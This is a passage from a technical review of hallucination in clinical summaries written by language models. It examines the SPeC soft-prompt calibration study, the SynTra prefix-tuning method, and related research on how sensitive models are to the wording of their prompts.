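Experiments support the general relationship. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, trained simple models on facts about films and varied the share of facts that appeared only once. As that share rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. Miao and Kearns also deliberately miscalibrated models by repeating some training examples, in some cases as few as 5%, which reduced hallucination by up to 40%.

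However, miscalibration alone does not prevent hallucination. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that, under similar assumptions, a model that often writes statements that were not in its training data will very probably hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated.

Developers don't have to choose between honest confidence and faithful summaries. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator, and otherwise responds "I don't know". It never hallucinates, and it could truthfully attach 100% confidence to every answer. It is miscalibrated only in the theorem's sense, because its output doesn't follow the frequencies of ordinary text. They conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, which have been trained only to predict text.

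The theorem's last assumption also fails for a summary whose facts are all in the record. The pneumonia note gives three more days of doxycycline, so "three" and "seven" are not equally likely to be right. Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical reason why a model must hallucinate when it works from a source document. Software can check each statement against the source and discard the ones that fail, though current checkers have limits.

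## What does soft-prompt calibration do, and does it reduce hallucination?

Soft-prompt calibration makes a model's summaries depend less on how someone words the instruction. In the study that introduced it, scores varied less, but the researchers never counted hallucinations, so we don't know whether the method makes summaries more faithful. The study dates from 2023 and its models are long out of date, but it still deserves a close look because a later review treated its steadier scores as a step towards clinical accuracy.

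### Ten requests for a summary

Chuang and colleagues wanted to help clinicians who have no experience writing prompts. These clinicians might ask a chatbot for advice, so the researchers asked ChatGPT "What is a good prompt for Clinical Notes Summarization?" in separate conversations and randomly picked ten of the answers. The shortest was "Summarize the following clinical notes." Another was a request for a concise overview of the patient's diagnosis, treatment plan and prognosis.

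A different instruction could produce a very different summary. In one chest X-ray report, the radiologist noted that a PICC line (a long, thin tube in a vein) had been removed, a Pleurx catheter (a chest drain) was still in place, and there was a pocket of trapped air on the right. Under one instruction, Flan-T5, a small open model from Google, wrote "Persistent right-sided loculated pleural air with no pneumothorax", which is close to what the report says. Under another, it wrote that the Pleurx catheter was gone and that there was an opacity "concerning for pneumonia". The first claim confuses the two tubes, and the second has no basis in the report.

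The ten instructions differ in what they ask for as well as how they are worded, though. One asks for medications and allergies and another for a prognosis, and the findings section of an X-ray report normally contains none of these. A model should respond differently to different requests, so some of the variation that soft-prompt calibration removes may be correct. Asking for something the record lacks may also make the model more likely to invent it.

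Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026), in *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, show how to check that two wordings mean the same thing. They reworded medical exam questions and kept a new version only if an entailment model found that it and the original implied each other. An LLM judge then filtered the remaining versions, and a clinical expert audited them. The more common check compares the texts' vectors, but it can give a high similarity score to "patient has chest pain" and "patient denies chest pain".

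### How the soft prompt works

Each of the three models in the SPeC study has an encoder, which turns the input text into vectors, and a decoder, which writes the summary from those vectors. SPeC freezes both and adds a second encoder, which starts as a copy of the first and is the only part that training changes.

1. A developer chooses a short phrase. In the main experiments it was "radiologist describe stable normality and abnormality exam".
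2. The trainable encoder turns this phrase into a vector, the soft prompt.
3. The frozen encoder processes each X-ray report on its own, and then again together with one of ChatGPT's instructions.
4. Software averages the soft prompt with the encoding of the report plus instruction, and measures how far the result is from the encoding of the report alone. Chuang and colleagues call this distance the InfoSUM loss.
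5. Training adjusts the trainable encoder to reduce the distance, and repeats the process until it stops improving.

If E stands for the frozen encoder and s for the soft prompt, then:

InfoSUM loss = distance between E(report) and ½ × [E(report + instruction) + s]

The distance was the mean squared error for Flan-T5 and cross-entropy for the other two models. The idea is that an instruction moves the encoding away from the report, and the soft prompt should move it back. Because the target is the report itself, this training needs no doctor-written summaries, so the paper calls SPeC "zero-shot". But the researchers had already fine-tuned the underlying models on X-ray reports and the radiologists' summaries of them, so the complete system did learn from doctors' text, including any unsupported statements in it.

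The formula has a consequence that the paper doesn't discuss. The soft prompt depends only on the chosen phrase, so after training it is the same vector for every report and every instruction. With mean squared error, the best such vector is:

s = average of [2 × E(report) − E(report + instruction)]

This corrects for the average effect of the instructions, but training s can't bring two instructions closer together. If two instructions produce encodings of the same report that are 10 units apart, averaging each with s leaves them 5 units apart, as would any fixed vector, trained or not. The loss doesn't reward the model for writing the same summary under both instructions.

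The loss can't penalise hallucinations either. The paper says the loss compares the clinical note with the "output summarization", but the formula contains only encodings of the input. The model doesn't need to write any summaries while the soft prompt is being trained, so there is no text to check for unsupported statements.

It is also unclear what happens when someone uses the trained system. According to the paper, the frozen decoder turns the soft prompt back into text, which goes into the model along with the report and the instruction. This is strange because the usual advantage of a soft prompt is that its numbers don't have to correspond to words. The paper gives no example of the decoded text and doesn't explain whether the averaging in step 4 still takes place.

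If the soft prompt does become text, SPeC amounts to adding the same few words to every instruction. That could plausibly make summaries steadier, since the ten prompts would have more in common. One could test this by adding the original phrase, without any training, and seeing how much of the effect remains, but Chuang and colleagues don't report this comparison.

### What the researchers measured

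Chuang and colleagues fine-tuned Flan-T5, BART and Pegasus to write the impression section of a chest X-ray report from its findings section. They trained the models on 91,544 reports from MIMIC-CXR and tested them on 200 others. They compared the summaries with the radiologists' impressions using only ROUGE, which can't show whether a summary is faithful.

The table shows the results for ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts. The standard deviation (SD) measures how far the scores for the ten instructions typically fall from their mean. The last two rows are calculated from the published means and SDs.

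| ROUGE-L | Flan-T5 | BART | Pegasus |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 0.4798 | 0.5341 | 0.5363 |
| Mean of ten instructions | 0.4986 | 0.5509 | 0.5493 |
| Mean with SPeC | 0.4973 | 0.5429 | 0.5509 |
| SD of ten instructions | 0.0079 | 0.0118 | 0.0069 |
| SD with SPeC | 0.0045 | 0.0076 | 0.0056 |
| Fall in SD | 43.1% | 35.6% | 18.9% |
| One SD below the mean | 0.4907 | 0.5391 | 0.5424 |
| One SD below the mean with SPeC | 0.4928 | 0.5353 | 0.5453 |

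The SD fell for all three models. The researchers also calculated ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 for each model, giving nine falls in total. These ranged from 10.8% to 43.1%, and the paper highlights the largest.

The paper's abstract says SPeC "bolsters performance", which is true compared with giving the model no instruction. In seven of the nine cases, the mean score was lower with SPeC than with the same ten instructions without it. Most of these drops were tiny, but BART lost about half the improvement from the instructions.

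The SDs are uncertain because each comes from only ten instructions. If the scores with and without SPeC were independent, a difference as large as Flan-T5's would arise by chance about one time in ten. They were not independent, because the same ten instructions produced both sets. The SD also fell for all three models. SPeC therefore probably reduced the variation, but ten instructions are too few to estimate the reduction as precisely as "43.1%".

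The variation was also small to begin with. For Flan-T5, the SD was only 1.6% of the mean, yet in the Pleurx example a change of instruction made the summary wrong. This is probably because each instruction's score is an average over 200 reports. If one instruction leads to bad summaries of 20 reports and another leads to bad summaries of a different 20, their averages can be identical, even though 40 patients would get a good summary under one instruction and a bad one under the other. A smaller SD therefore doesn't show that the summaries of any one patient's report became more alike.

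### When a steadier score is a worse one

For someone who writes poor prompts, the score for a weak instruction matters more than the average score. One estimate of that score is the mean minus one SD. By this measure, SPeC helped with Flan-T5 and Pegasus but hurt with BART, whose score fell from 0.5391 to 0.5353 because its mean dropped by 0.0080 while its SD shrank by only 0.0042.

We can also calculate how bad an instruction must be before SPeC pays off. For BART, the two effects balance when:

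0.5509 − 0.0118k = 0.5429 − 0.0076k

This gives k = 1.9, so SPeC would raise the score only for instructions that score at least 1.9 SDs below the mean. If the scores follow a bell curve and SPeC doesn't change how the instructions rank, that is about one instruction in 35. For Flan-T5 the break-even point is 0.4 SDs below the mean, so roughly a third of instructions would benefit, and for Pegasus most would.

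All these differences are under one point on ROUGE's scale of 0 to 100, and a clinician might never notice them. But they still show that less variation isn't a benefit in itself, because a method can reduce variation by lowering the scores of strong instructions as well as by raising those of weak ones. With BART, calibration seems mostly to have lowered the strong scores.

The result also depends on the phrase the developer chooses in step 1. With "##1" and "##2", strings outside the models' vocabulary, SPeC reduced Flan-T5's SD by 16.4% instead of 43.1%, and the mean ROUGE-L dropped to 0.4890. The score one SD below the mean was then 0.4824, clearly worse than the 0.4907 without SPeC. The length of the phrase mattered less, as variation fell at every length tested.

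So the method, which is meant to make wording matter less, still depends on the wording of one phrase. A developer can at least choose and test that phrase once, whereas every user would otherwise have to write a good instruction. But the researchers compared only one sensible phrase with meaningless ones, so we don't know how much the results would differ between two sensible phrases. Their phrase also includes "stable", which in radiology means a finding has not changed. If that word remains after decoding, it might push the summaries towards reporting no change.

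### The edema example

Chuang and colleagues reproduce one radiology report and its summaries under three of the instructions, with and without SPeC. The report compares an X-ray with one taken four hours earlier. It describes mild pulmonary edema (fluid in the lungs) as unchanged and puts the heart at the upper limit of normal size. It also notes that any fluid around the lungs is small in amount, and that calcium deposits make it harder to rule out pneumonia. The radiologist's own summary was "Unchanged, mild pulmonary edema. No radiographic evidence pneumonia."

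The ROUGE-1 scores in the table come from comparing each of Flan-T5's summaries with that text, word by word.

| Instruction | Without SPeC | ROUGE-1 | With SPeC | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for history and current symptoms | "Mild pulmonary edema is unchanged" | 0.62 | Edema unchanged, no consolidation, extensive calcifications | 0.56 |
| Asks for a brief summary of condition and history | "Mild congestive heart failure." | 0.17 | Edema unchanged, little or no fluid around the lungs, calcifications limit the check for pneumonia | 0.42 |
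| "Summarize the following clinical notes." | "Mild pulmonary edema is unchanged. Mild cardiomegaly. No pneumonia." | 0.71 | "Mild pulmonary edema, slightly improved compared to the prior exam." | 0.33 |

For this one report, two of the three summaries written without SPeC have a hallucination. One hallucination is heart failure, a common cause of pulmonary edema that the report doesn't mention. The other is cardiomegaly, or an enlarged heart, which contradicts the report. With SPeC, the first two summaries are faithful and only the third has a hallucination. The second is much better than the version without SPeC.

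The remaining hallucination is serious. The report states twice that nothing has changed, but the summary says the edema has "slightly improved". A doctor who believed this might reduce treatment that wasn't working. The same instruction without SPeC produced a correct statement about the edema. The paper's discussion warns that poor instructions may lead to incorrect summaries without SPeC, but it doesn't mention this error, which occurred with SPeC.

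The scores in the table follow the same pattern as the study's main finding. With SPeC, the SD of the three ROUGE-1 scores fell from 0.29 to 0.11, and their mean fell from 0.50 to 0.44. By this measure, the summaries became steadier and slightly worse. The scores don't show that SPeC removed two hallucinations and added a new one, and the summary that reported an enlarged heart had the highest score of all.

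Three summaries of a single report, chosen by the researchers, show that SPeC can both add and remove errors, but they aren't enough to estimate how often it does either.

### Why steady summaries can be wrong

A model can make the same mistake under every instruction, as Gemma 2 did on many exam questions. Making its summaries more consistent reduces hallucination only if they converge on the right version more often than on the wrong one, and the InfoSUM loss does not depend on which version is right.

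Variation between summaries can be useful. If a model writes that the catheter is in place under one instruction and gone under another, the disagreement is a sign that something needs checking. A method that makes the summaries agree without correcting them removes that sign.

It is still reasonable to think SPeC could reduce hallucination. In the Pleurx example, the model wrote a wrong summary with one instruction and a much better one with another. If poor instructions cause some hallucinations, a method that makes them work more like good ones should prevent some of those errors. Pulling the encoding back towards the report could also make a model rely more on the report and less on what the instruction suggests. Both ideas are easy to test, but the study didn't test them.

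The argument for soft-prompt calibration is strongest for people who write poor prompts and don't know it. In *Open (Clinical) LLMs are Sensitive to Instruction Phrasings*, Ceballos Arroyo, Munnangi and colleagues (2024) asked doctors, nurses and other medical professionals to write instructions for 16 tasks, such as using a patient's notes to list their drugs or decide whether they have diabetes. They tried each person's instructions on seven small open models. The gap between the best and worst instruction reached 0.6 in AUROC on the yes-or-no tasks and 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1 on the listing tasks.

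Some novices consistently wrote better instructions than experienced users of language models, so a hospital couldn't solve the problem by letting only experienced staff write prompts. The real spread may be wider than the study found, because Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues hired 20 people but used the instructions of only 12, dropping those who wrote poor ones or didn't finish. But the models were small even for 2024, and the tasks had short, fixed answers, so the gaps are a poor guide to how much summaries from a current model would vary.

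### Simpler ways to deal with poor prompts

A hospital can avoid most of this problem by writing the instruction itself, so that physicians receive a finished draft, as they did in the Stanford pilot. Developers can then test several instructions and keep the best. Hegselmann and colleagues tried three prompt formats for GPT-4 on ten examples and rejected one because its summaries for patients were full of medical jargon.

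Some bad instructions are also easy to fix. *Improving Large Language Models’ Summarization Accuracy by Adding Highlights to Discharge Notes* reports that when ChatGPT was given the prompt "Give me a summary of this note", its summary was longer than the note, so the researchers asked for "a short summary" instead. A clinician who saw the long summary would probably do the same, though a false statement would be much harder to notice than the length.

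Software can also rewrite a user's instruction. *Do Physicians Know How to Prompt?* (2023) describes a method for visit notes that starts with a generic prompt from the user. A language model uses the prompt to write summaries for one section of the note, compares them with reference summaries, and suggests improvements. It then writes a new prompt for that section based on those suggestions. Unlike SPeC, this method needs reference summaries, and if they contain unsupported details, the new prompt may instruct the model to include such details. But the new prompt is ordinary text, so a clinician can read it, and it works with commercial models whose internal numbers are not public.

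SPeC needs access to a model's encoder, and most current chat models don't have a separate one. So it is useful only to people who type their own instructions into an older kind of model that the hospital runs itself.

### What became of SPeC

A medical informatics journal published the SPeC paper in March 2024. Later that year, in *Prospects for AI clinical summarization to reduce the burden*, Lee, Vogt and Kumar (2024) called SPeC "a breakthrough in addressing the variability of AI outputs". They wrote that it makes summaries more stable and consistent, "which is critical for clinical accuracy and reliability". Stability may be necessary for reliability, but the SPeC study didn't measure accuracy, and a reader could easily take this to mean that SPeC had made summaries more accurate.

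The review also gives some details that don't match the August 2023 version of the paper. It lists BERT among the models, but that version used BART, which is a different model. It includes BERTScore among the measures, but that version used only ROUGE. It also says the study highlighted variation across kinds of clinical notes as a limitation, but Chuang and colleagues tested only X-ray reports and merely warned that other notes might be harder because of their terminology and abbreviations.

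*Medical Summarization in Practice* (Rauf and Papay, 2026) describes a system that drafts discharge summaries in a German hospital. It cites SPeC only as one of several examples of prompt optimisation, and the system doesn't use it. No other group appears to have repeated the SPeC experiment, and nobody seems to have measured SPeC's effect on faithfulness.

Such a test would take fairly little work, because the summaries are only a line or two long. Two clinicians could check the summaries of 50 reports under three instructions, with and without SPeC, for a total of 300 summaries. The test would probably detect a large effect, since a model as weak as Flan-T5 is likely to make many errors. Nobody has done it, and the more likely reason is that researchers have moved on to much better models.

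### Are newer models still sensitive to wording?

Newer models still change their answers when someone rewords the instruction, though the best recent evidence comes from extracting facts, not writing summaries. Murin (2026), in *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction*, had two versions of GPT-5.4 fill in the same form from 1,500 discharge summaries in MIMIC-IV. The models had to choose the main reason for admission from a list of 47 categories and record 17 facts, such as whether the patient had a palliative care consultation. One prompt presented the form as continuous prose, one asked the model to quote the evidence first, and one was a questionnaire. All three asked for exactly the same information, unlike ChatGPT's ten instructions in the SPeC study.

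With the full-size model, changing the prompt changed the model's answer for the main reason for admission in about one note in eight. With the small model, GPT-5.4 nano, two prompts led to different answers on between 26% and 32% of notes in a larger sample. Changing the model mattered more, as the two models gave different answers on almost half of the notes with the same prompt. Murin set the temperature to 0, so random word choice doesn't explain the differences. Some of the differences are probably harmless, because the categories overlap and a patient can have more than one good reason for being in hospital.

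The 17 facts are more relevant to hallucination. The model could answer "yes", "no" or "not documented", where "no" meant that the summary explicitly ruled something out. Only 1.9% of disagreements between prompts were "yes" against "no". In 68.6%, one prompt produced "no" and another "not documented", and at least one of those answers must be wrong because a discharge summary either rules something out or it doesn't.

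In a written summary, this kind of mistake would be a false denial. If nobody asked a patient about falls and the summary reads "no history of falls", that claim is unsupported, and the next doctor may not ask either. False denials were common among the hallucinations that Asgari and colleagues found. The GPT-5.4 results suggest that a prompt's wording can affect whether a model reports missing information as a denial. A larger model didn't clearly help. Median kappa for agreement between prompts was 0.69 for the small model and 0.68 for the full one. When "no" and "not documented" counted as the same answer, the figures rose to 0.81 and 0.91.

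Murin also tried to make the prompts agree. Software identified facts on which the questionnaire differed from the other two prompts, and the full-size model then rewrote the questionnaire. After two rounds, targeted disagreements fell from 547 to 75. This method has the same weakness as SPeC because it aimed for agreement with the other prompts, and no clinician had checked which answers were right. If the questionnaire had been correct and the other two wrong, the rewriting would have made it worse.

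Asking a model for greater accuracy doesn't always help much. In *Prevalent knowledge omissions*, researchers had several models rewrite medical literature for patients and added prompts aimed at distortions seen in earlier results. The rewritten texts improved only a little, and they concluded that, as a general trend, quality depends more on the model than on how the prompt is phrased. The prompts didn't forbid adding outside knowledge, so stricter instructions might have worked better.

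### When the record changes instead

Even if a model responded to the instruction with perfect consistency, changes in the record could still affect its summaries. Rauf and Papay kept the instruction fixed and changed only the layout of the patient data. Their system, which runs the open model Mistral Small 3.2 on the hospital's own computers, summarised the records of 31 patients, with the data laid out in four formats. Three clinicians rated the summaries from 1 to 5.

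JSON, a format that groups data under labels, averaged 3.0, compared with 2.6 for plain text. The gap was wider for patients with long stays (3.2 against 2.2). In written feedback comparing the two, clinicians criticised a plain-text summary for hallucinated follow-up steps. The study is small, but a difference of this size suggests that developers should test the layout of the record as carefully as the wording of the prompt. Rauf and Papay looked for the best format instead of trying to make every format perform alike, which avoids the trade-off that hurt BART.

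They also measured consistency and correctness separately. The system summarised each of five patients' records ten times, and the summaries of the same patient were very similar, with a median BERTScore above 0.90. But in the same study, JSON summaries scored 0.875 on average against the doctors' real discharge letters, and clinicians gave them only 3 out of 5. Two summaries with a BERTScore of 0.90 can therefore still differ in important ways.

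How a patient speaks can matter too. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) tested whether models changed their advice about how urgently a patient needs care when researchers rewrote the patient's description in a different tone. GPT-4o matched the physicians' recommendations in 91.7% of the original cases, slightly more than individual clinicians did (90.5%). When the patient used more colourful language, its accuracy fell by 10 percentage points, a much larger drop than the clinicians'. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model, fell by 16 points. These models are no longer current, and the study tested advice on urgency rather than summaries, but AI scribes also have to work with patients who describe the same pain in very different ways.

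Extra medical training doesn't reliably keep a model's answers steady when questions are reworded. Alkaeed and colleagues compared 16 open models on 200 medical questions, with up to ten rewordings of each. Some medical models were among the steadiest, but others were no better than general models of the same size. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) reports a separate test of older models, which usually handled synonyms but often failed when the sentence structure changed. In one example, a model correctly diagnosed a smoker's chronic lung disease, then switched to pulmonary edema after the question was rearranged.

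A model's confidence is a poor indicator of this instability. Alkaeed and colleagues found only a weak link between changes in a model's confidence and changes in its answer, and many models remained overconfident even when they were unstable or often wrong.

Developers can also let prompts vary and adjust for the differences afterwards. *CARE* uses an LLM judge, which needs its own prompt, to find doubtful summary sentences. It compared a generic prompt with prompts written for each type of document, and used labelled examples to reset the flagging threshold for each prompt. Resetting the threshold made up for many of the differences in prompt quality, although a better prompt could still make the system more efficient. SPeC lacks labelled examples showing which summary sentences the record supports.

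## Can a soft prompt be trained against hallucination directly?

SPeC's training made summary scores steadier but didn't test whether the summaries were accurate. A soft prompt can be trained against hallucination more directly, using a task where software can detect made-up content. Researchers tried this in 2023, and afterwards one model wrote clearly fewer clinical reports with unsupported content. A second may have improved too. Both models are long out of date and no clinician checked the reports, but this is probably the best evidence that a soft prompt can reduce hallucination in clinical text.

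### A task with detectable errors

Training a model against hallucination requires software to score thousands of its answers. *Teaching Language Models to Hallucinate Less with Synthetic Tasks* (Jones, Palangi and colleagues, 2023) explains why this is hard with summaries. Suppose a model summarises a meeting and mentions a "fixed liability response". A simple program can't check whether anyone at the meeting used that term. A person or an LLM judge could, but checking at every training step would be slow and expensive, and the checker would sometimes be wrong.

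The method, SynTra (for "synthetic transfer"), gets around this with an artificial task. The model receives a list of 100 random names and has to return the first five that start with a certain letter. Any name in the answer that isn't on the list is a hallucination, which a simple text search can find. In the paper's illustration, the list includes Elis Smith, Joe James and Ella Towns. The model is supposed to return the names starting with E, but it adds "Elanor James", who isn't on the list.

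The models also have to fail a training task often, or they would have nothing to learn from it. Jones and colleagues used Orca and Vicuna, two open models with 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Both gave exactly the right answer less than 1% of the time, and more than 83% of their answers included a name that wasn't on the list. The researchers had first tried asking models to reverse the words of a sentence or to interleave two sentences. The models did badly at these tasks too, but their mistakes didn't look like hallucinations. When asked to interleave two sentences, for instance, they often wrote one after the other.

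Training on lists of names could improve medical notes, plausibly because random names give a model no familiar pattern to rely on. It has to use what is in the input, as it should with an unusual drug dose. But Jones and colleagues concede that they don't know which properties of a task make the training carry over to other tasks.

### Prefix-tuning and the combined loss

SynTra is based on prefix-tuning, a way of training soft prompts that Li and Liang (2021) introduced in *Prefix-Tuning*. It works like this:

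1. Software places the new vectors next to the text input and keeps the model itself fixed.
2. The model processes both, and the software measures how far the result is from the desired answer.
3. The software calculates how a small change to each number in the vectors would affect that distance, and adjusts the numbers to reduce it.
4. After many rounds, the finished vectors accompany every request.

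Li and Liang added vectors at every layer of the model and trained as few as 0.1% as many parameters as full fine-tuning. With a larger set of vectors, their method scored slightly below full fine-tuning on news summaries (a ROUGE-L of 36.1 against 37.3). However, it outperformed full fine-tuning on articles about topics missing from the training data, which gives some reason to hope that vectors trained on one task could help with another.

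Jones and colleagues used a simpler version with ten vectors, placed only at the model's input, right after the system message (the standing instructions that come before a user's request). Each vector has 5,120 numbers, so training adjusted 51,200 numbers and left the model's 13 billion parameters unchanged.

The vectors could easily learn the wrong lesson from the names task. Correct answers in that task never contain a line break, for example, so a model might learn to avoid line breaks altogether, although a clinical note needs them. To prevent this, the researchers added a second set of 50,000 prompts with questions about short passages of text. On these, the vectors should change the model's behaviour as little as possible. The combined loss is:

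total loss = α × names loss + (1 − α) × reference loss

- The names loss is low when the model gives a high probability to the one correct list of names.
- The reference loss is low when the model's token probabilities on the passage questions are nearly the same with the vectors as without them.
- α sets the balance between the two, and the researchers used 0.5.

With equal weights, a change that lowers the names loss by 0.4 but raises the reference loss by 0.6 increases the total loss, so training would move away from it.

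### The test on clinical reports

The researchers then had both models write a four-part clinical report for each of the 207 simulated visits in ACI-Bench. GPT-4 compared each report with the conversation, picked out any unsupported passages and scored the report from 0 to 10. Any score below 10 counted as a hallucination, so the table shows the share of reports with at least some unsupported content.

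| Version | Orca | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 47.0% | 50.2% |
| Vectors trained on names only | 44.8% | 83.1% |
| Vectors trained on names and reference questions (SynTra) | 28.6% | 42.3% |
| Whole model trained on names only | 45.4% | 66.3% |
| Whole model trained on names and reference questions | 47.0% | 50.5% |

With SynTra, Orca's rate fell by 18.4 percentage points, from roughly 97 reports to 59. (These figures come from the paper's table; its text gives the drop as 16 points.) The original models' system message already included an instruction to use "only the provided context", so this improvement was beyond what that instruction achieved.

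Most of the rates have a standard error of about 3.5 points, which is how much they would typically vary with a different sample of 207 visits. If we treat the results with and without SynTra as independent, the standard error of the difference is about 4.8 points for Orca:

√(3.5² + 3.3²) ≈ 4.8

Orca's drop is almost four times its standard error, and chance alone would produce a change that large only about once in 7,000 comparisons. Vicuna's drop of 7.9 points is only 1.6 times its standard error, which chance would produce about once in nine comparisons. The 95% range for Vicuna runs from a fall of 18 points to a rise of 2, so SynTra may not have helped Vicuna at all.

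These standard errors reflect only the variation from which visits were chosen. Training the vectors again from a different starting point might give a better or worse result, and the paper doesn't report how much results vary between training runs.

Vicuna was at a disadvantage because the researchers chose the training settings using Orca and didn't have the resources to repeat the search. But Orca's results outside medicine were modest too. Its hallucination rate fell from 12.2% to 10.5% when it answered questions using web pages, and from 18.1% to 15.8% when it summarised meetings. Either drop could be due to chance. Vicuna's rate on meetings rose slightly, from 31.4% to 33.3%. More than 80% of Orca's average improvement across the three tasks comes from the clinical reports, and nobody has explained why the hallucination rate fell so much more on those reports.

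The reference questions were essential. Without them, Vicuna's hallucination rate rose to 83.1%, far more than chance could explain. Line breaks may be part of the reason, since the share of Vicuna's clinical reports that contained any fell from 83.1% to 28.5%. (The two figures of 83.1% are a coincidence.) Jones and colleagues suggest that a model that has learned to avoid line breaks may stop writing where it would normally start a new line. But this can't explain Orca's results, because training on names alone barely changed its use of line breaks, yet adding the reference questions still cut its hallucination rate by 16 points. Training on names probably changed the models' output in other ways that nobody measured.

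### Fewer errors or fewer details?

The researchers tested whether the models had simply written less. They used software that recognises medical terms and quantities, and counted how many of the terms and quantities in each report also appeared in the conversation.

| Version | Terms not in the conversation | Terms in the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Orca, original | 9.9 | 17.2 |
| Orca with SynTra | 8.0 | 16.9 |
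| Vicuna, original | 9.4 | 17.6 |
| Vicuna with SynTra | 6.3 | 15.0 |
| Vicuna, whole model trained on names only | 1.4 | 0.2 |

Orca kept nearly all the terms that came from the conversation, so its improvement doesn't seem to come from leaving things out. Vicuna lost about 15% of them, which suggests that SynTra made some of its omissions worse. The last row shows why the second count is necessary, since that version of Vicuna had by far the fewest unsupported terms but its reports contained almost nothing from the visit.

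The counts are rough. The software could count "hypertension" as unsupported when the patient said "high blood pressure", and it sometimes found the word "rib" inside "prescribe". It would also miss many contradictions, because it counts "chest pain" as supported even if the patient denied having any.

With the researchers' first judging prompt, GPT-4 found hallucinations in under 3% of outputs. They thought this was far too low, so they switched to a company's internal prompt that they couldn't publish. The true rate for Orca could therefore be well above or below 47%. The comparison between versions is more trustworthy, because GPT-4 judged them all the same way and played no part in the training.

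### Training the whole model instead

Jones and colleagues also trained all 13 billion parameters on the same tasks. On the names, this worked better than the vectors, but it gave almost no benefit on clinical reports. With the reference questions included, Orca's rate stayed at 47.0% and Vicuna's went from 50.2% to 50.5%. On meeting summaries, Orca's rate rose from 18.1% to 28.0%.

The researchers' explanation is that a whole model can learn more of the names task's irrelevant quirks, whereas the vectors' 51,200 numbers leave less room for them. This is plausible, but the comparison was not quite fair, because the researchers tried several settings for the vectors and chose the best, while they copied the settings for the whole model from an earlier project. Training all of Vicuna also reduced its errors on web questions and meetings, and its average across all three tasks (33.7%) was almost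 the same as with the vectors (33.4%).

### Later attempts

*Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness via Synthetic Tasks* (2025) extends the idea of artificial tasks with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers. Half of its roughly 10,000 training examples have passages altered to contradict real-world facts. A model can answer these correctly only by using the passage, just as Orca could find the right names only by using the list.

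The most recent attempt to train a soft prompt against hallucination concerns question answering. Siddiqui, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Lightweight Reliability*, trained on questions that each came with a correct answer and a false one. Part of their loss is:

loss = (1 − μ) × loss on "I don't know" + μ × loss on the correct answer − λ × loss on the false answer + β × change from the original model

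Because of the minus sign, training lowers the probability of the false answer. μ rises during training, from 0.4 to 0.9 for one of the two models, so the model first learns to output answers like "I don't know" and then to give more correct answers. The last term serves the same purpose as SynTra's reference loss.

The gains were small. On medical questions, the share of false answers from Gemma 3, an open model from Google, fell from 62.0% to 57.7%, while correct answers stayed at about 29%. With the 500 questions per dataset the paper describes, chance would produce a difference that large about one time in six. Llama 3.1 gave fewer false answers (64.3% instead of 67.3%) but also fewer correct ones (19.0% instead of 22.0%).

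A written instruction had a much bigger effect on Llama. Adding "Reply 'I don't know' if you don't know the answer" reduced its false answers to 47.3%, but also reduced its correct answers to 15.3%. The same instruction slightly increased Gemma's false answers. Soft prompts trained against hallucination in summaries could reduce hallucinations but add omissions.

### Other soft prompts for medical summaries

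Several groups have trained soft prompts to imitate human-written medical summaries, without a term in the loss for hallucination. None of them counted the statements in the generated summaries that the source didn't support.

*UF-HOBI at "Discharge Me!"* (Lyu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) came closest. The researchers trained a soft prompt for GatorTronGPT, a medical language model with 20 billion parameters, to write two sections of the discharge summary. The soft prompt beat full fine-tuning on two automatic measures meant to reflect factual correctness (0.284 against 0.250 on AlignScore, and 0.371 against 0.344 on MEDCON). Three clinicians rated 25 samples and gave the two sections 3.36 and 3.29 out of 5 for correctness. But they rated only the soft-prompt version, so we can't tell from their scores whether it made fewer errors than the fine-tuned one.

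The same group had already used GatorTronGPT to turn short doctor-patient dialogues into notes. *Automatic Summarization of Doctor-Patient Encounter Dialogues Using Large Language Model* (Lyu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) measured only how similar the generated notes were to reference notes, and that measure can miss serious errors. In one example, an older model, T5, wrote "Muscle pain, no joint pain" when the reference note said the patient had no muscle pain.

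*RadAdapt* (Van Veen, Van Uden and colleagues, 2023) compared prefix-tuning with LoRA, which trains small sets of extra numbers inside the model's layers, for writing the impressions in CT and MRI reports. LoRA scored higher (40.8 against 38.4) on F1-RadGraph, a measure of factual correctness that compares the findings in the model's impression with those in the radiologist's. Like ROUGE, F1-RadGraph does not use the source record. Three radiologists read some of the LoRA model's impressions, but none from prefix-tuning. They noticed that the original radiologists' impressions sometimes included information missing from the findings, so both methods had learned partly from unsupported statements. In one case the model described an abnormality as "consistent with prior studies" when the original radiologist had written that there were no prior studies to compare.

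LoRA also did better in Shernazarov, Svitsov and Shi's *Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Medical Text Summarization* (2026), which used research articles instead of patient records. With the largest model, LoRA scored 43.5 on ROUGE-1 and the soft prompt scored 37.2. The study didn't measure faithfulness, and its design may have encouraged hallucination. The articles averaged 3,100 words, but the models received only the first 512 tokens, less than a fifth of a typical article. The reference summaries covered the whole article, so training probably rewarded the models for generating results that weren't in their input.

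### Access to the model

To train a soft prompt, a developer must be able to insert vectors where the model expects tokens and calculate how each number in them affects the output. Most commercial models accept and return only text, so a customer can do neither. A hospital also can't paste the finished vectors into a chat window. Siddiqui and colleagues used open models for this reason. Van Veen and colleagues note that written prompts remain useful when a model's internals are inaccessible. Jones and colleagues left adapting SynTra to such models for future work.

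A company that sells a closed model could train the vectors itself. So could a hospital that runs an open model on its own computers, like the German hospital in the previous section. The hospital would still need powerful hardware, because the software has to trace the effect of each vector through the entire model. Jones and colleagues were training only 51,200 numbers, but with 80 gigabytes of graphics memory, the largest model they could use had 13 billion parameters. The hospital would probably also have to repeat the training whenever it changed models, because the vectors are fitted to one model's internal numbers.

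It would need a harder task as well. Orca and Vicuna failed almost every time when asked to pick five names from a list of 100, but a current model would probably make few mistakes, and a model can't learn much about avoiding hallucination from a task it already does well.

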